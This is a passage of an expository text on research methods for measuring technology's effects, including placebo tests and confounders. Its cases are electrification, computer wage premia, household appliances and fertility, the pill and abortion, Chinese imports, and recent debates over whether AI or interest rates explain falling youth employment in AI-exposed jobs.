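Damron's own data, drawn from North Carolina reports, follow 714 individual cotton mills. The share using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. More productive mills may have found it easier to buy motors, so Damron compared the change in each mill after it switched with the change in mills that had not. Output and productivity both rose more in the mills that switched. The additional machinery and energy explained little of the increase in output per worker, and the electrified mills had not moved to better products or added night shifts. By elimination, this supports the idea that the gain came from reorganising the work. But the evidence is indirect, and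 a new manager who arrived with the motors would produce the same pattern.

### What happened near cheap power

David's account implies that factories everywhere should have gained little from electricity in its early years. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Powering Up Productivity*. Before the 1920s, electricity was hard to send over long distances, and dams produced it far more cheaply than most other power plants. Factories close to dams therefore had an advantage, especially in industries that used a lot of power.

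They used a 1912 map to find which urban counties had a hydroelectric plant within 70 km, the distance beyond which cheaper electricity seemed to bring no benefit. They measured each industry's need for power by how much it had used per dollar of output in 1890, before factories had electrified. Then they tested whether industries that needed more power pulled further ahead of others in counties near a plant than in counties farther away.

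Suppose that productivity in flour milling grew by 40% near dams and 25% elsewhere, while in cigar making it grew by 20% and 16%. These figures are invented. Growth in milling exceeded growth in cigar making by 20 percentage points near dams and by 9 elsewhere, so the estimated effect is 11 points. The subtraction removes the effects of anything that helped all industries near dams, such as good river transport, and anything that helped millers everywhere, such as a better grinding machine.

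A comparison of 142 industries in 134 areas found that by 1900, being near a dam raised labour productivity by 4% in an industry that needed a lot of power (the 75th percentile) relative to one that needed little (the 25th). The advantage grew to about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. The same calculation for 1880, when factories had no electricity, showed no advantage. This is a useful placebo test because falling water had powered mills long before dams generated electricity, so industries that needed a lot of power might always have done better near it.

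Fiszbein and colleagues also showed why national figures had suggested a long delay. When they ignored location and compared industries only by how much power they needed, they found no gain until 1930. Most factories in the early years were too far from cheap electricity, so the gains of the few that had it did not show up in the comparison.

The gains near dams probably went beyond savings on energy. Within about ten years, industries there that used a lot of power had more capital per worker, more production workers, fewer craftsmen and a wider range of occupations. Some factories had adapted earlier. A textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, ran on electric motors from 1894 because the riverbank was too steep for a waterwheel, and the printing industry was mostly electric by 1900. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the price or absence of electricity, and that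 reorganising production was less of a barrier than David had thought.

The evidence is stronger for a gain by 1920 than for one by 1900. Some of the dams on the 1912 map might not have existed in 1900. When Fiszbein and colleagues used only the 44 large plants that did, the results were much noisier, although they still showed a gain by 1920. Their figures for 1920 imply that 1% more electric power per dollar of output raised output per worker by 1.5%, so doubling the power would almost triple output per worker. That is too large an effect for electricity alone, which suggests that being near a dam also helped industries that used a lot of power in some other way, or that the data on electricity use are poor.

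The study doesn't rule out David's explanation either. Owners near dams had the most to gain from rebuilding, so their speed doesn't show that rebuilding as quickly would have been profitable for others. The census figures also combine all of a county's factories in an industry, so productivity may have risen because new factories replaced old ones, as David would have expected. Damron found several obstacles to electrification in North Carolina. Steam-powered mills were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones, which suggests that past investment mattered. Corporations electrified more than partnerships and single owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant electrified more than those farther away.

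Electrification also affected the farm workers in the cotton debate by helping to create factory jobs that could draw them away. In *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2020) used local hydroelectric potential to predict where high-voltage lines would go. They estimated that between 1910 and 1940 electrification raised the share of factory operatives in the average county by 3.5 percentage points and reduced the share of farmers by 2.9 points. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction in farmers at 2.1 points, which was 18% of their total decline. A historian who looked only at farms could easily have credited the part of the decline caused by electrification to tractors.

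### Too much credit and too little

People tend to credit a visible machine with the effects of a less visible technology used alongside it. Anyone could see a reaper in a wheat field, but a rust-resistant variety looked much like the wheat it replaced. The less visible technology may also leave no trace in the statistics, as when new wheat varieties kept yields from falling. A forecaster who made this mistake in 1910 might have expected reapers to quadruple productivity in any country that imported them, including countries where plant disease was about to ruin the local wheat. To avoid the mistake, the forecaster would have had to ask what else farmers changed when they bought the machine, and what would have got worse without those changes.

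*Engines of Growth*, a counterfactual study of farm tractors and the equipment used with them, estimates that mechanization had raised American GDP by more than 8% as of 1954. That is three times Fogel's upper bound for what railways saved on farm freight, although the two figures measure different things. Tractors could have had this effect even if plant breeders and fertiliser makers also deserve a large share of the credit for modern harvests.

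The opposite error is to dismiss a technology because its effects take time to appear. An economist looking for electricity's effect in the national figures for 1905 would have found almost none, much as Solow did with computers in 1987. Fewer than one in ten mills in North Carolina used electricity at the time, and many owners elsewhere had only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor.

But a technology that will never do much also has little effect in its early years, so a forecaster can use the story of the electric motor to excuse almost any disappointment. One way to distinguish a technology that is slow to take effect from one that will never do much is to look at early adopters in favourable conditions. If factories next to dams that used a lot of power had gained nothing from electricity by 1920, there would have been little reason to expect gains elsewhere once the power lines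 arrived. They did gain, which was a reason to expect further gains as cheap electricity spread. Their results were a weaker guide to the size of those gains, because the factories that electrified first were often the ones with the most to gain.

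## Comparison groups that should show no effect

The economists who studied factories near dams ran their placebo test on a year before electricity arrived. Researchers can also run one on a group that lacked the technology, or on an object that could not have caused the effect. If the effect still appears, something other than the technology is producing at least part of it.

### Computers, pencils and pay

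American college graduates earned 38% more than high-school graduates in 1979 and 55% more in 1989. Economists mostly attributed the widening gap to either foreign competition or new technology, and computers were spreading through offices at the time. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, Krueger (1993) asked whether people who used a computer at work earned more because of it.

A national household survey had asked about computer use in October 1984 and October 1989. Between those dates, the share of workers who used a computer rose from about 25% to 37%, according to the working-paper version, Krueger (1991). Computer users were better paid, but they were also better educated, so Krueger adjusted for one difference after another:

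| Adjusted for | Extra hourly pay of computer users, 1989 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and similar traits | 21% |
| The same traits and 8 broad occupations | 18% |
| The same traits and 44 narrower occupations | 14% |
| The same traits, 44 occupations and 48 industries | 11% |

A gap that shrinks with every adjustment might shrink further if the survey had recorded more about each worker. Krueger looked for comparisons that would test for this. People who used a computer only at home earned 7% more than people who used none, while people who used one only at work earned about 18% more. If computer use were only a sign of ability, those two figures should have been closer. Among secretaries, who all do roughly the same job, computer users earned 9% more. Temporary-employment agencies in four cities told Krueger that a secretary with computer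 skills typically earned $12.77 an hour, while an otherwise identical secretary without them earned $9.14.

However, the computer use associated with the highest pay was e-mail. Krueger thought this was probably because senior executives used e-mail, which was obviously not why they were highly paid.

Krueger concluded that using a computer raised pay by 10–15%, and that the spread of computers could account for a third to a half of the increase in the extra pay that went with education. In the working paper, the extra pay that went with a year of schooling rose from 7.6% in 1984 to 8.6% in 1989, but only from 6.9% to 7.5% when computer use was held fixed. Computers therefore seemed to explain about 40% of the increase, if computer use was what raised pay.

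DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, tested that condition with three German surveys that asked about many workplace tools besides computers. The pay gap between computer users and other workers was about as large in Germany as in the United States. But people who used a pen or pencil at work also earned over 10% more than otherwise similar people. So did people who used calculators or telephones, and people who worked sitting down.

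Pencils cost almost nothing and nearly everyone can use one, so employers had no reason to pay extra for the skill. People who used pencils at work tended to have certain kinds of jobs, and the adjustments for education and experience had not accounted for everything that made those jobs better paid. The same could be true of computers. DiNardo and Pischke had shown that a pay gap between people who used computers and people who didn't was not enough to conclude that employers were rewarding computer skills.

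The pencil comparison does not prove that computers made no difference to pay. Suppose computer users earn 17% more than similar workers and pencil users earn 12% more. If hidden differences between workers inflate both figures equally, the true effect of using a computer is 5 percentage points. But if employers chose more carefully who got a computer than who got a pencil, those differences would inflate the computer figure more, and the true effect could be zero. We cannot work out the size of the error in the computer figure from the pencil figure.

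Computers could also have widened pay gaps without earning their users anything extra. If a secretary's computer makes a manager more productive, the manager may get the raise. Krueger's estimates left out such effects. Later work looked for them by comparing industries instead of individual workers. Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998), in *Computing Inequality*, found that employers' demand for graduates had grown strongly for decades, mostly because individual industries were hiring a more educated workforce, and that this shift was faster in industries that used computers more. However, the timing is awkward. Most of the growth in inequality after 1979 came in the early 1980s, as *Computers and the Wage Structure* points out, and in 1984 fewer than one in ten American workplaces had a personal computer. (Many more had terminals connected to a larger machine.)

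Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, repeated the pencil test on the next German survey, from 1998–99. Pencil users still earned 5.7% more than non-users, but the difference almost disappeared after adjustments for education, experience and the tasks people did at work. After the same adjustments, computer users still earned about 13% more than non-users, and 8% more after further adjustments for employer and detailed occupation.

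Spitz-Oener offered a tentative explanation. In 1979, computer users and pencil users had much the same jobs, such as office worker, technician or sales clerk. Twenty years later, pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians or nurses. Meanwhile, the occupations that adopted computers fastest had shifted from routine tasks towards analysis and dealing with people, which paid better. This fits the theory that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules and make people more productive in other tasks.

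The new results made it plausible again that computer use raises wages, but they did not confirm Krueger's estimate. Pencils were a good placebo in 1979 because pencil users resembled computer users. Later, pencil users were mostly a different group, so the loss of their wage premium was weak evidence that hidden differences between workers no longer inflated the premium for computers. Adjusting for tasks is also debatable, because tasks are a mediator if computers cause people to do more analytical work.

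### Appliances and the baby boom

American women had an average of 3.8 children in 1900 and 2.3 in 1940. By 1960, the average had risen by about 1.3. In 2005, Jeremy Greenwood and two co-authors proposed that washing machines, refrigerators, frozen food and other household technology helped cause this baby boom by reducing the time it took to raise a child.

Bailey and Collins (2011), in *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?*, tested this explanation in several ways and found no support for it. Household technology had already been improving in the decades before the boom, while birth rates fell. Between 1940 and 1960, counties where more homes had electricity and appliances had lower birth rates, and counties where ownership grew faster had smaller increases in births. Women who had electricity in early adulthood later had fewer children. The Amish, a Christian group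 that restricts modern technology, used far fewer modern appliances than other Americans but also had a sizeable baby boom.

Greenwood, Seshadri and Vandenbroucke (2015), in *Measurement Without Theory, Once Again*, replied that the county comparisons did not test their theory, because richer families bought appliances first and also had fewer children. Suppose an appliance leads any family that buys one to have 10% more children. Rich families who would have had 2 children buy the appliance and have 2.2, while poor families who can't afford it have 3. Counties with more appliances will then have lower birth rates, even though the appliance raises births in every family that buys it. In 1940, counties with above-average appliance ownership had about 70 births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age, compared with 86 elsewhere.

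Bailey and Collins had adjusted for income, but Greenwood and colleagues showed that this might not be enough. They simulated 500 counties of 1,500 households, in which a new technology cut the time needed to raise children by 20%. Over ten simulated years, the share of households using it rose from 30% to 97% and fertility rose by 9%. They then ran simplified versions of Bailey and Collins's calculations on the simulated counties. Even after adjusting for income, they found that appliances were associated with fewer births.

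The simulation shows that a negative correlation is compatible with the theory, but it isn't evidence for the theory, because Greenwood and colleagues chose the model's settings partly to reproduce that correlation. The simulation also makes appliances look like a modest cause, since a 9% increase in fertility would be less than a third of the actual 32% rise in the 1940s, even with nearly every household adopting the technology within the decade.

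Greenwood and colleagues had a different answer for the Amish, who do use some household technology. All Amish groups use washing machines, which take over the heaviest household chore, and many have gas-powered refrigerators, stoves and water heaters. On this account, the Amish had less of the technology rather than none. Greenwood and colleagues note that the Amish baby boom was also smaller than the national one, as their theory would predict.

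This weakens the Amish test, but perhaps not by much. The main description of Amish appliances they quote comes from a 1989 book and covers changes "since 1940", so some of those appliances may have arrived after the boom. An Amish boom with few appliances still suggests that something else was raising births. It could have been something most Americans shared, such as the recovery from the Depression, but not military service, which Amish men refused. The Amish are also hard to study because national surveys don't identify them directly. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, picked out likely Amish respondents by combinations of speaking Pennsylvania Dutch, having no telephone and farming. A rule that requires having no telephone will tend to select the families that use the least technology.

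Electricity may also affect births in two opposite ways. Vidart (2024), *Revisiting the Link Between Electrification and Fertility*, studied the earlier decline, from 1900 to 1940. Appliances saved time at home, which could raise births, but electricity also raised women's wages, so staying home with a child meant giving up more pay. Mothers rarely had paid jobs in those years, so the wage effect should have been weaker for them. Vidart found that electrification reduced births much less among women who were already mothers in 1910 than among women who were not.

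In Vidart's model, electrification accounts for 3.1% of the decline in fertility. The wage effect alone would have accounted for 4.3%, and the time-saving effect alone would have raised fertility slightly. So Bailey and Collins's results could be correct even if appliances encouraged some couples to have children. But both effects are small. If they were also small after 1940, household technology was a minor cause of the baby boom, whichever side is right about the correlations.

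### The pill and abortion

American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. Over the next two decades, young women married and had children later, and entered professions that few women had joined before. Almost half of female college graduates born in 1950 married before 23, compared with fewer than 30% of those born in 1957. Women made up about 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980.

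Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued in *The Power of the Pill* (2002) that the pill had helped cause these changes. A woman who could reliably avoid pregnancy could start a long professional training without giving up sex or rushing into marriage. National trends alone could not establish this, since the women's movement and new laws against discrimination arrived in the same years, so Goldin and Katz used differences between states. In the 1960s most states did not let unmarried women under 21 get the pill without a parent's consent. States relaxed these rules at different times, mostly by lowering the age of legal adulthood. Goldin and Katz found that college women who had access to the pill at a younger age were less likely to marry early.

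But abortion was becoming legal at about the same time. A few states legalised it around 1970, and the Supreme Court did so nationwide in January 1973. When a state lowered the age of adulthood to 18, it could give young women the right to consent to an abortion as well as to a prescription for the pill. A study that recorded only the law on the pill could therefore have attributed the effect of legal abortion to the pill.

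*Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (Myers 2012), an early version of the work, argued that previous studies had classified state laws inconsistently and had not adequately accounted for access to abortion. Myers compiled a new record of when young unmarried women in each state could get the pill, when abortion became legal and when they could consent to it themselves. The useful cases were those where the dates differed. If the pill was what delayed marriage, marriage should have come later wherever young women could get the pill, including places where they could not yet get a legal abortion.

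Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, found that access to the pill had little effect on whether women married or had children young, while access to abortion led large numbers of them to delay both. By Myers's estimates, legal abortion reduced the number of teenage mothers by about a third and teenage brides by about a fifth. Trends in sexual behaviour suggested that the pill encouraged young women to have sex before marriage. This may be why it did little to reduce early births, since more frequent sex could have roughly cancelled out the lower chance of pregnancy from each encounter.

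Jones (2019) explained in *At a Crossroads* that many studies had credited access to contraception with delaying marriage and motherhood, and had credited that delay with improving women's education, employment and pay. Myers's results called contraception's effect on marriage and motherhood into question, but there was very little evidence on whether abortion access had produced the economic gains instead. The claim that the pill delayed marriage among young women now looks weak, but the pill's effect on their careers is less settled.

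Myers's comparison measures only what happened when some young women gained access to the pill a few years before others. If the pill changed what all women expected of marriage and work, including women too young to get it, the change would have appeared in every state at once and the comparison would not have shown it.

### Chinese imports and computers

The dispute over trade and technology that Krueger had entered in 1991 intensified after 2000, when American manufacturing employment fell steeply. Factories were using more computers and robots, but imports from China were also growing fast, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Because both were increasing at the same time, economists could not separate their effects using national figures.

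David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2015), in *Untangling Trade and Technology*, compared places instead. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. A zone's exposure to trade depended on how many of its workers made things that China was exporting, such as furniture or toys. Rising American demand could also increase imports, so they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's growth. They measured a zone's exposure to computers by the share of its workers who had routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and repetitive production work, before the study period.

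The two kinds of exposure had different effects. Employment fell in zones that competed with Chinese imports, mainly in manufacturing and among people without a college degree. In a related paper, *The China Syndrome* (2013), the same economists estimated that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Zones with many routine jobs had no overall fall in employment. They lost mid-paid clerical and production jobs but gained higher-paid and lower-paid jobs.

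The two effects could be separated because exposure to Chinese competition and exposure to computers were almost uncorrelated, unlike exposure to AI and exposure to remote work. Chinese competition affected particular industries, such as furniture and clothing, whose American factories were concentrated in smaller towns, many of them in the South. Computers affected particular occupations, such as clerks and bookkeepers, many of whom worked in large cities. Each kind of place could therefore serve as a placebo group for the other cause. If computers had been reducing overall employment, employment should have fallen in cities with a lot of routine office work and few import-competing factories.

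Comparing zones still can't detect an effect that computers had everywhere, just as comparing counties missed much of what railways did. The share of routine jobs measures exposure to computers, not how many anyone bought. And some factory owners may have automated because of Chinese competition, in which case part of trade's effect came through computers.

### When such a test is convincing

A good placebo group is exposed to the other likely causes but not to the technology. German pencil users in 1979 met this condition well, because they did the same sort of work as computer users. The Amish met it less well, because they had washing machines and avoided the draft. A group that differs from the main one in too many ways is uninformative whatever the result, since any of the differences might explain a missing effect.

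The test is also more useful if it measures the rival cause. DiNardo and Pischke showed that something besides computer skills was raising office workers' pay, but they could not say what it was or how much of the premium would remain without it. Myers recorded the abortion laws and could estimate the effects of both causes. Vacancies for AI-exposed jobs fell in 2020, before generative AI, which shows that other shocks can reduce those vacancies. It does not show that the same shocks explain a fall in 2023.

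Finding no effect in the placebo group is reassuring only if the estimate is precise. Suppose a placebo test of junior copywriter employment before ChatGPT's release had estimated a change of zero jobs, plus or minus 8,000. The test would have passed, but the result would also have been consistent with an existing decline of 6,000 jobs.

Researchers can also run too many tests. If they check 20 irrelevant objects and count any result that chance would produce one time in 20, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect, assuming the tests are independent. The pencil result was not this kind of fluke, because several ordinary office tools showed the same pattern in repeated surveys. The opposite abuse, trying ten placebo groups and publishing only the ones that showed no effect, is harder to detect. Choosing the groups and publishing the list before looking at the outcomes makes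 both problems much less likely.

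## Jobs exposed to AI and the interest-rate explanation

The best-known study of AI and young workers uses experienced workers as a comparison group. The reasoning is that a slump in an occupation should hurt everyone in it, while an AI system that does only the simplest tasks should mostly hurt newcomers. Critics of the study reply that the youngest group of workers can shrink even when employers treat all ages alike.

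### How an exposure score is built

Any such study first has to rank occupations by AI exposure. The most common score comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, who took the US government's lists of the tasks in each occupation and had the language model GPT-4 rate them. Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a task counts fully if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if halving the time would require additional software.

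Suppose a payroll clerk has 20 tasks. An AI model alone could speed up 12 of them, four would need extra software, and AI can't help with the other four. Counting all tasks equally, the clerk's score is (12 + 4 × ½) / 20 = 0.70. Researchers usually sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Plumbers and cleaners are in the bottom fifth, and accountants, receptionists and software developers are in the top fifth. A high score does not predict that a job will disappear; chief executives, for example, are also in the top fifth.

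Some data record only a worker's industry or broad occupational group, so researchers average the AI-exposure scores of the detailed occupations within it. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026), the averages range from 0.069 for construction and mining workers to 0.741 for computing and mathematical workers. Averaging hides differences between occupations, since a programmer and a caretaker at the same software firm get the same industry score.

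### The shortfall among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. About 30% of the records lacked a job title, so the researchers filled in the occupation from the same worker's other records where possible.

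Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell to about 0.89 of its November 2022 level in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose to about 1.10 in the other three fifths. The 19% shortfall is the relative difference between these figures (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

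The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers in these jobs became less likely to leave them, which is the opposite of what mass dismissals would produce. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample, so there was no sign of general displacement either.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these results are consistent with the hypothesis that AI has begun to affect entry-level employment, but they call the estimates descriptive, not causal.

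### The case for interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue that the decline in AI-exposed jobs began too early for AI to be the main cause. They analysed 238 million online job advertisements and found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. That timing fits the start of the interest-rate rises better than the release of ChatGPT. In their view, employment fell later than vacancies because firms that stop hiring lose workers gradually.

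They also doubt that firms could have replaced beginners so quickly. In the version of the payroll study they examined, almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not let firms build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and it launched a business version with data safeguards that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

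There is some evidence against the idea that firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

The interest-rate explanation requires that higher rates hurt exposed jobs more than others, which is plausible given the industries these jobs are in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. Vacancies also fell more steeply for exposed jobs in early 2020, which suggests that these jobs are vulnerable to economic shocks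 in general.

Iscenko and Curto Millet's most important argument concerns the placebo group. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. If there are 100 workers of each age, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300, a fall of 25%, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The group aged 26 to 30 still has 500 members, because 100 people join it as 100 others turn 31.

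A milder cut in hiring has a similar effect, spread over several years. Suppose that employers recruit only 22-year-olds and permanently reduce their intake from 100 a year to 80:

| Years since the cut | Workers aged 22–25 | Change from the start | Workers aged 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 500 |
| 1 | 380 | −5% | 500 |
| 2 | 360 | −10% | 500 |
| 3 | 340 | −15% | 500 |
| 4 | 320 | −20% | 500 |
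| 5 | 320 | −20% | 480 |

A single cut in hiring therefore produces a loss of employment among young workers that grows for four years, while older workers are unaffected. The payroll records show a similar pattern, so experienced workers are a much weaker placebo group. Their steady employment rules out shocks that made firms dismiss people of all ages in exposed jobs, but not shocks that made firms stop recruiting.

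The example explains why young people did worse than older people, but not why young people in exposed jobs did worse than other young people. Either hiring fell more in exposed jobs, or those jobs rely more on people who start work at 22 or later, as jobs requiring a degree do. The second explanation looks weaker because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations where few people have degrees.

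Job advertisements offer some support for a general hiring freeze. Within the most exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022. Actual hires seem to have followed a different pattern. Using Census Bureau records, Tucker (2026) found in *You’re (not) Hired* that hiring of young workers to replace people who had left dropped abruptly when ChatGPT appeared, relative to such hiring of older workers in the same industries. Both findings could be right if firms advertised junior jobs and then left them empty or gave them to people with experience.

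### How well the interest-rate explanation holds up

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Without the adjustment, among firms present in the data since 2018, employment growth among young workers was 17.9 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. With it, the gap was 17.8 points.

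The control for interest rates is weak, so this result does not settle the question. The control comes from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and two co-authors, who estimated how employment in different occupations had responded to changes in monetary policy. Those responses came mostly through industries that produce goods, so construction scores high and office work scores low. It may therefore be a poor measure of how the 2022 rate increases affected a software firm that had relied on cheap capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged in February 2026 that it is also less detailed than the AI score and does not distinguish young workers from old ones. If a control misses the way higher rates affected office jobs, adding it will leave the estimate unchanged whether or not higher rates were responsible.

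Both sides cite the same 2020 study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its data to show that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that monetary policy has a larger effect on workers whose tasks are easy to automate. Both findings can be true, because the tasks that were easy to automate before 2020 were not necessarily ones a language model can do. Meng and Chen used their own measure, but it predicted responses to monetary policy so poorly that they could neither confirm nor rule out the interest-rate explanation.

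Tucker found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI (measured state by state) fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Tucker then estimated how industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Exposed industries were not unusually sensitive, and monetary shocks up to 2023 may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young employment by mid-2025. The method counts only the unexpected part of the rate increases, so their full effect could be larger. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that interest rates were the main cause.

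The other argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked. It grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, although the Federal Reserve had stopped raising rates in 2023 and later lowered them. But the table above shows that a gap can keep widening for four years after a single cut in hiring if hiring stays low. So the widening is evidence against this explanation only if cheaper borrowing should already have revived hiring in exposed jobs.

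Data from the next year or two could test this explanation. If one lasting cut in hiring in the spring of 2022 fully explains the gap among 22- to 25-year-olds, that gap should now stop widening, and a smaller one should develop among people in their late twenties. Further widening among the youngest would mean that something is still reducing their hiring.

Some details fit an AI explanation better than an interest-rate one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with the AI model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. An increase of one standard deviation in handing tasks over was associated with a fall of about 10% in the employment of young workers, while working with AI had no clear association. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this difference. Meng and Chen found a relationship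 in the same direction in a national survey, but their estimate was imprecise and depended on how they treated earlier trends. The occupations where people hand over the most work also include receptionists and customer-service workers, whose jobs firms can cut without using AI.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The payroll data also contain a large pre-trend. During the pandemic, employment of young workers rose in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The difference peaked in mid-2020 at about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level and has since fallen by about 30 points. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the first 13 points of the fall only undid the pandemic boom, returning exposed jobs to their earlier relative position by about November 2022, and the other 17 points took them below it.

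They argue that a passing boom can explain the fall to the old level but not the fall below it, because a reversal should have stopped there. This is a reasonable argument against treating the entire decline as a correction of pandemic hiring, but it assumes that exposed jobs would have settled at the old level without AI.

On average, the decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it, which is harder to reconcile with a large effect of ChatGPT. The fall of 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022 works out to a little over 5 points a year. The next 17 points took about three and a half years, or a little under 5 points a year. AI could have taken over as the cause just as the correction ended, but a single cause that began in 2020, such as remote work, might produce a similar path.

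Frank and colleagues looked for the same early start in state unemployment-insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025, which they used to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. Exposed workers normally have a much lower risk than others. From early 2022 their advantage shrank sharply, and in some later quarters it vanished. Their risk began to rise months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards.

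They then let the effect of AI exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Exposed workers had seemed to face a large additional rise in unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release, but with this adjustment the additional rise was no longer statistically significant. A study that dates AI's effects from November 2022 can therefore easily attribute to AI a change that was already under way.

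The unemployment claims data are weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. Interest rates changed for the whole country at once, so anything else that began in early 2022 and lasted through 2023 would fit the data nearly as well, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The data also largely miss the decline in hiring that the payroll study found, because graduates who never got a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

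Frank and colleagues also studied such graduates, using more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Those who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap appeared before late 2022. Both the payroll records and the profiles therefore suggest that young people's prospects in exposed jobs were worsening before generative AI could have had much effect.

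Comparisons within firms suggest that any AI effect began later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's young workers equally, as higher interest rates might. In February 2026 they reported that the relative decline in this comparison became significant only in 2024, and concluded that the earlier fall was probably at least partly due to other causes. A start in 2024 is also consistent with the time firms needed to install AI systems.

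The within-firm estimates have become less reliable since then. In August 2025, the reported decline for the most exposed fifth was 11.7 log points, or about 11%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same firm selection rules to improved data through June 2026, the decline was 5.3 log points and no longer statistically significant. With looser rules, it was about 7 log points and significant. The second most exposed fifth had a larger decline, about 11 log points, but if AI exposure drove the decline, we would expect the most exposed fifth to have the largest. The comparison is also biased against finding an effect of AI, because it removes any job losses that AI spreads evenly across a firm.

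### Education as a rival explanation

Adjusting for education changes the payroll estimate far more than adjusting for interest rates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of each occupation's workers with a college degree in 2017, the estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank from −0.179 to −0.091. In the sample of firms present since 2021, it shrank from −0.193 to −0.059, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

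Education could be a confounder. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. In that case the shortfall would be concentrated in graduate jobs, which are also the ones exposed to AI, and −0.09 would be closer to AI's effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that education may instead be a mediator, the channel through which AI affects work, because generative AI is best at the written-down knowledge that people learn in formal education. If so, −0.18 would be the better figure. They treat the two numbers as the ends of a range.

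The 2017 degree share is more like a second measure of AI exposure. It can't be a mediator, because generative AI did not change it. If AI mostly threatens work based on formal knowledge, an occupation's degree share helps indicate how exposed it is, and the regression will attribute some of AI's effect to the degree share, which lowers the estimate for AI exposure. Confounding would produce the same drop.

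The adjustment also leaves few useful comparisons. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a degree share above 35%, so there are no low-exposure graduate jobs to compare with high-exposure ones. This is partly why the standard error rises from 0.036 to 0.053.

Looking at graduate and non-graduate occupations separately helps a little. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, with less difference between more and less exposed jobs. Where at most 30% have degrees, it fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. It is hard to explain the second result by graduates being worse prepared. *Class of 2026*, from the labour-market think tank EPI, also reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people with and without degrees. EPI takes this as a sign that AI is not driving the weakness,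 since young people without degrees are less exposed to it. The rise among those without degrees is also a problem for explanations that apply only to graduates.

### The same pattern in earlier downturns

If exposed jobs are simply the ones where beginners do badly in downturns, the pattern should have appeared before generative AI. Meng and Chen tested this with public data on employment by industry and age in 21 states. They applied today's exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, then compared the results with those for 2022 to late 2025.

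Their measure subtracts twice. They take the change in young employment in exposed industries minus the change in other industries, then subtract the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44. The figures are changes in log employment multiplied by 100, which are roughly percentages when they are small:

| | 2001 | 2008–09 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
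| Ages 22–24, other industries | 6.2 | −9.0 | 8.2 |
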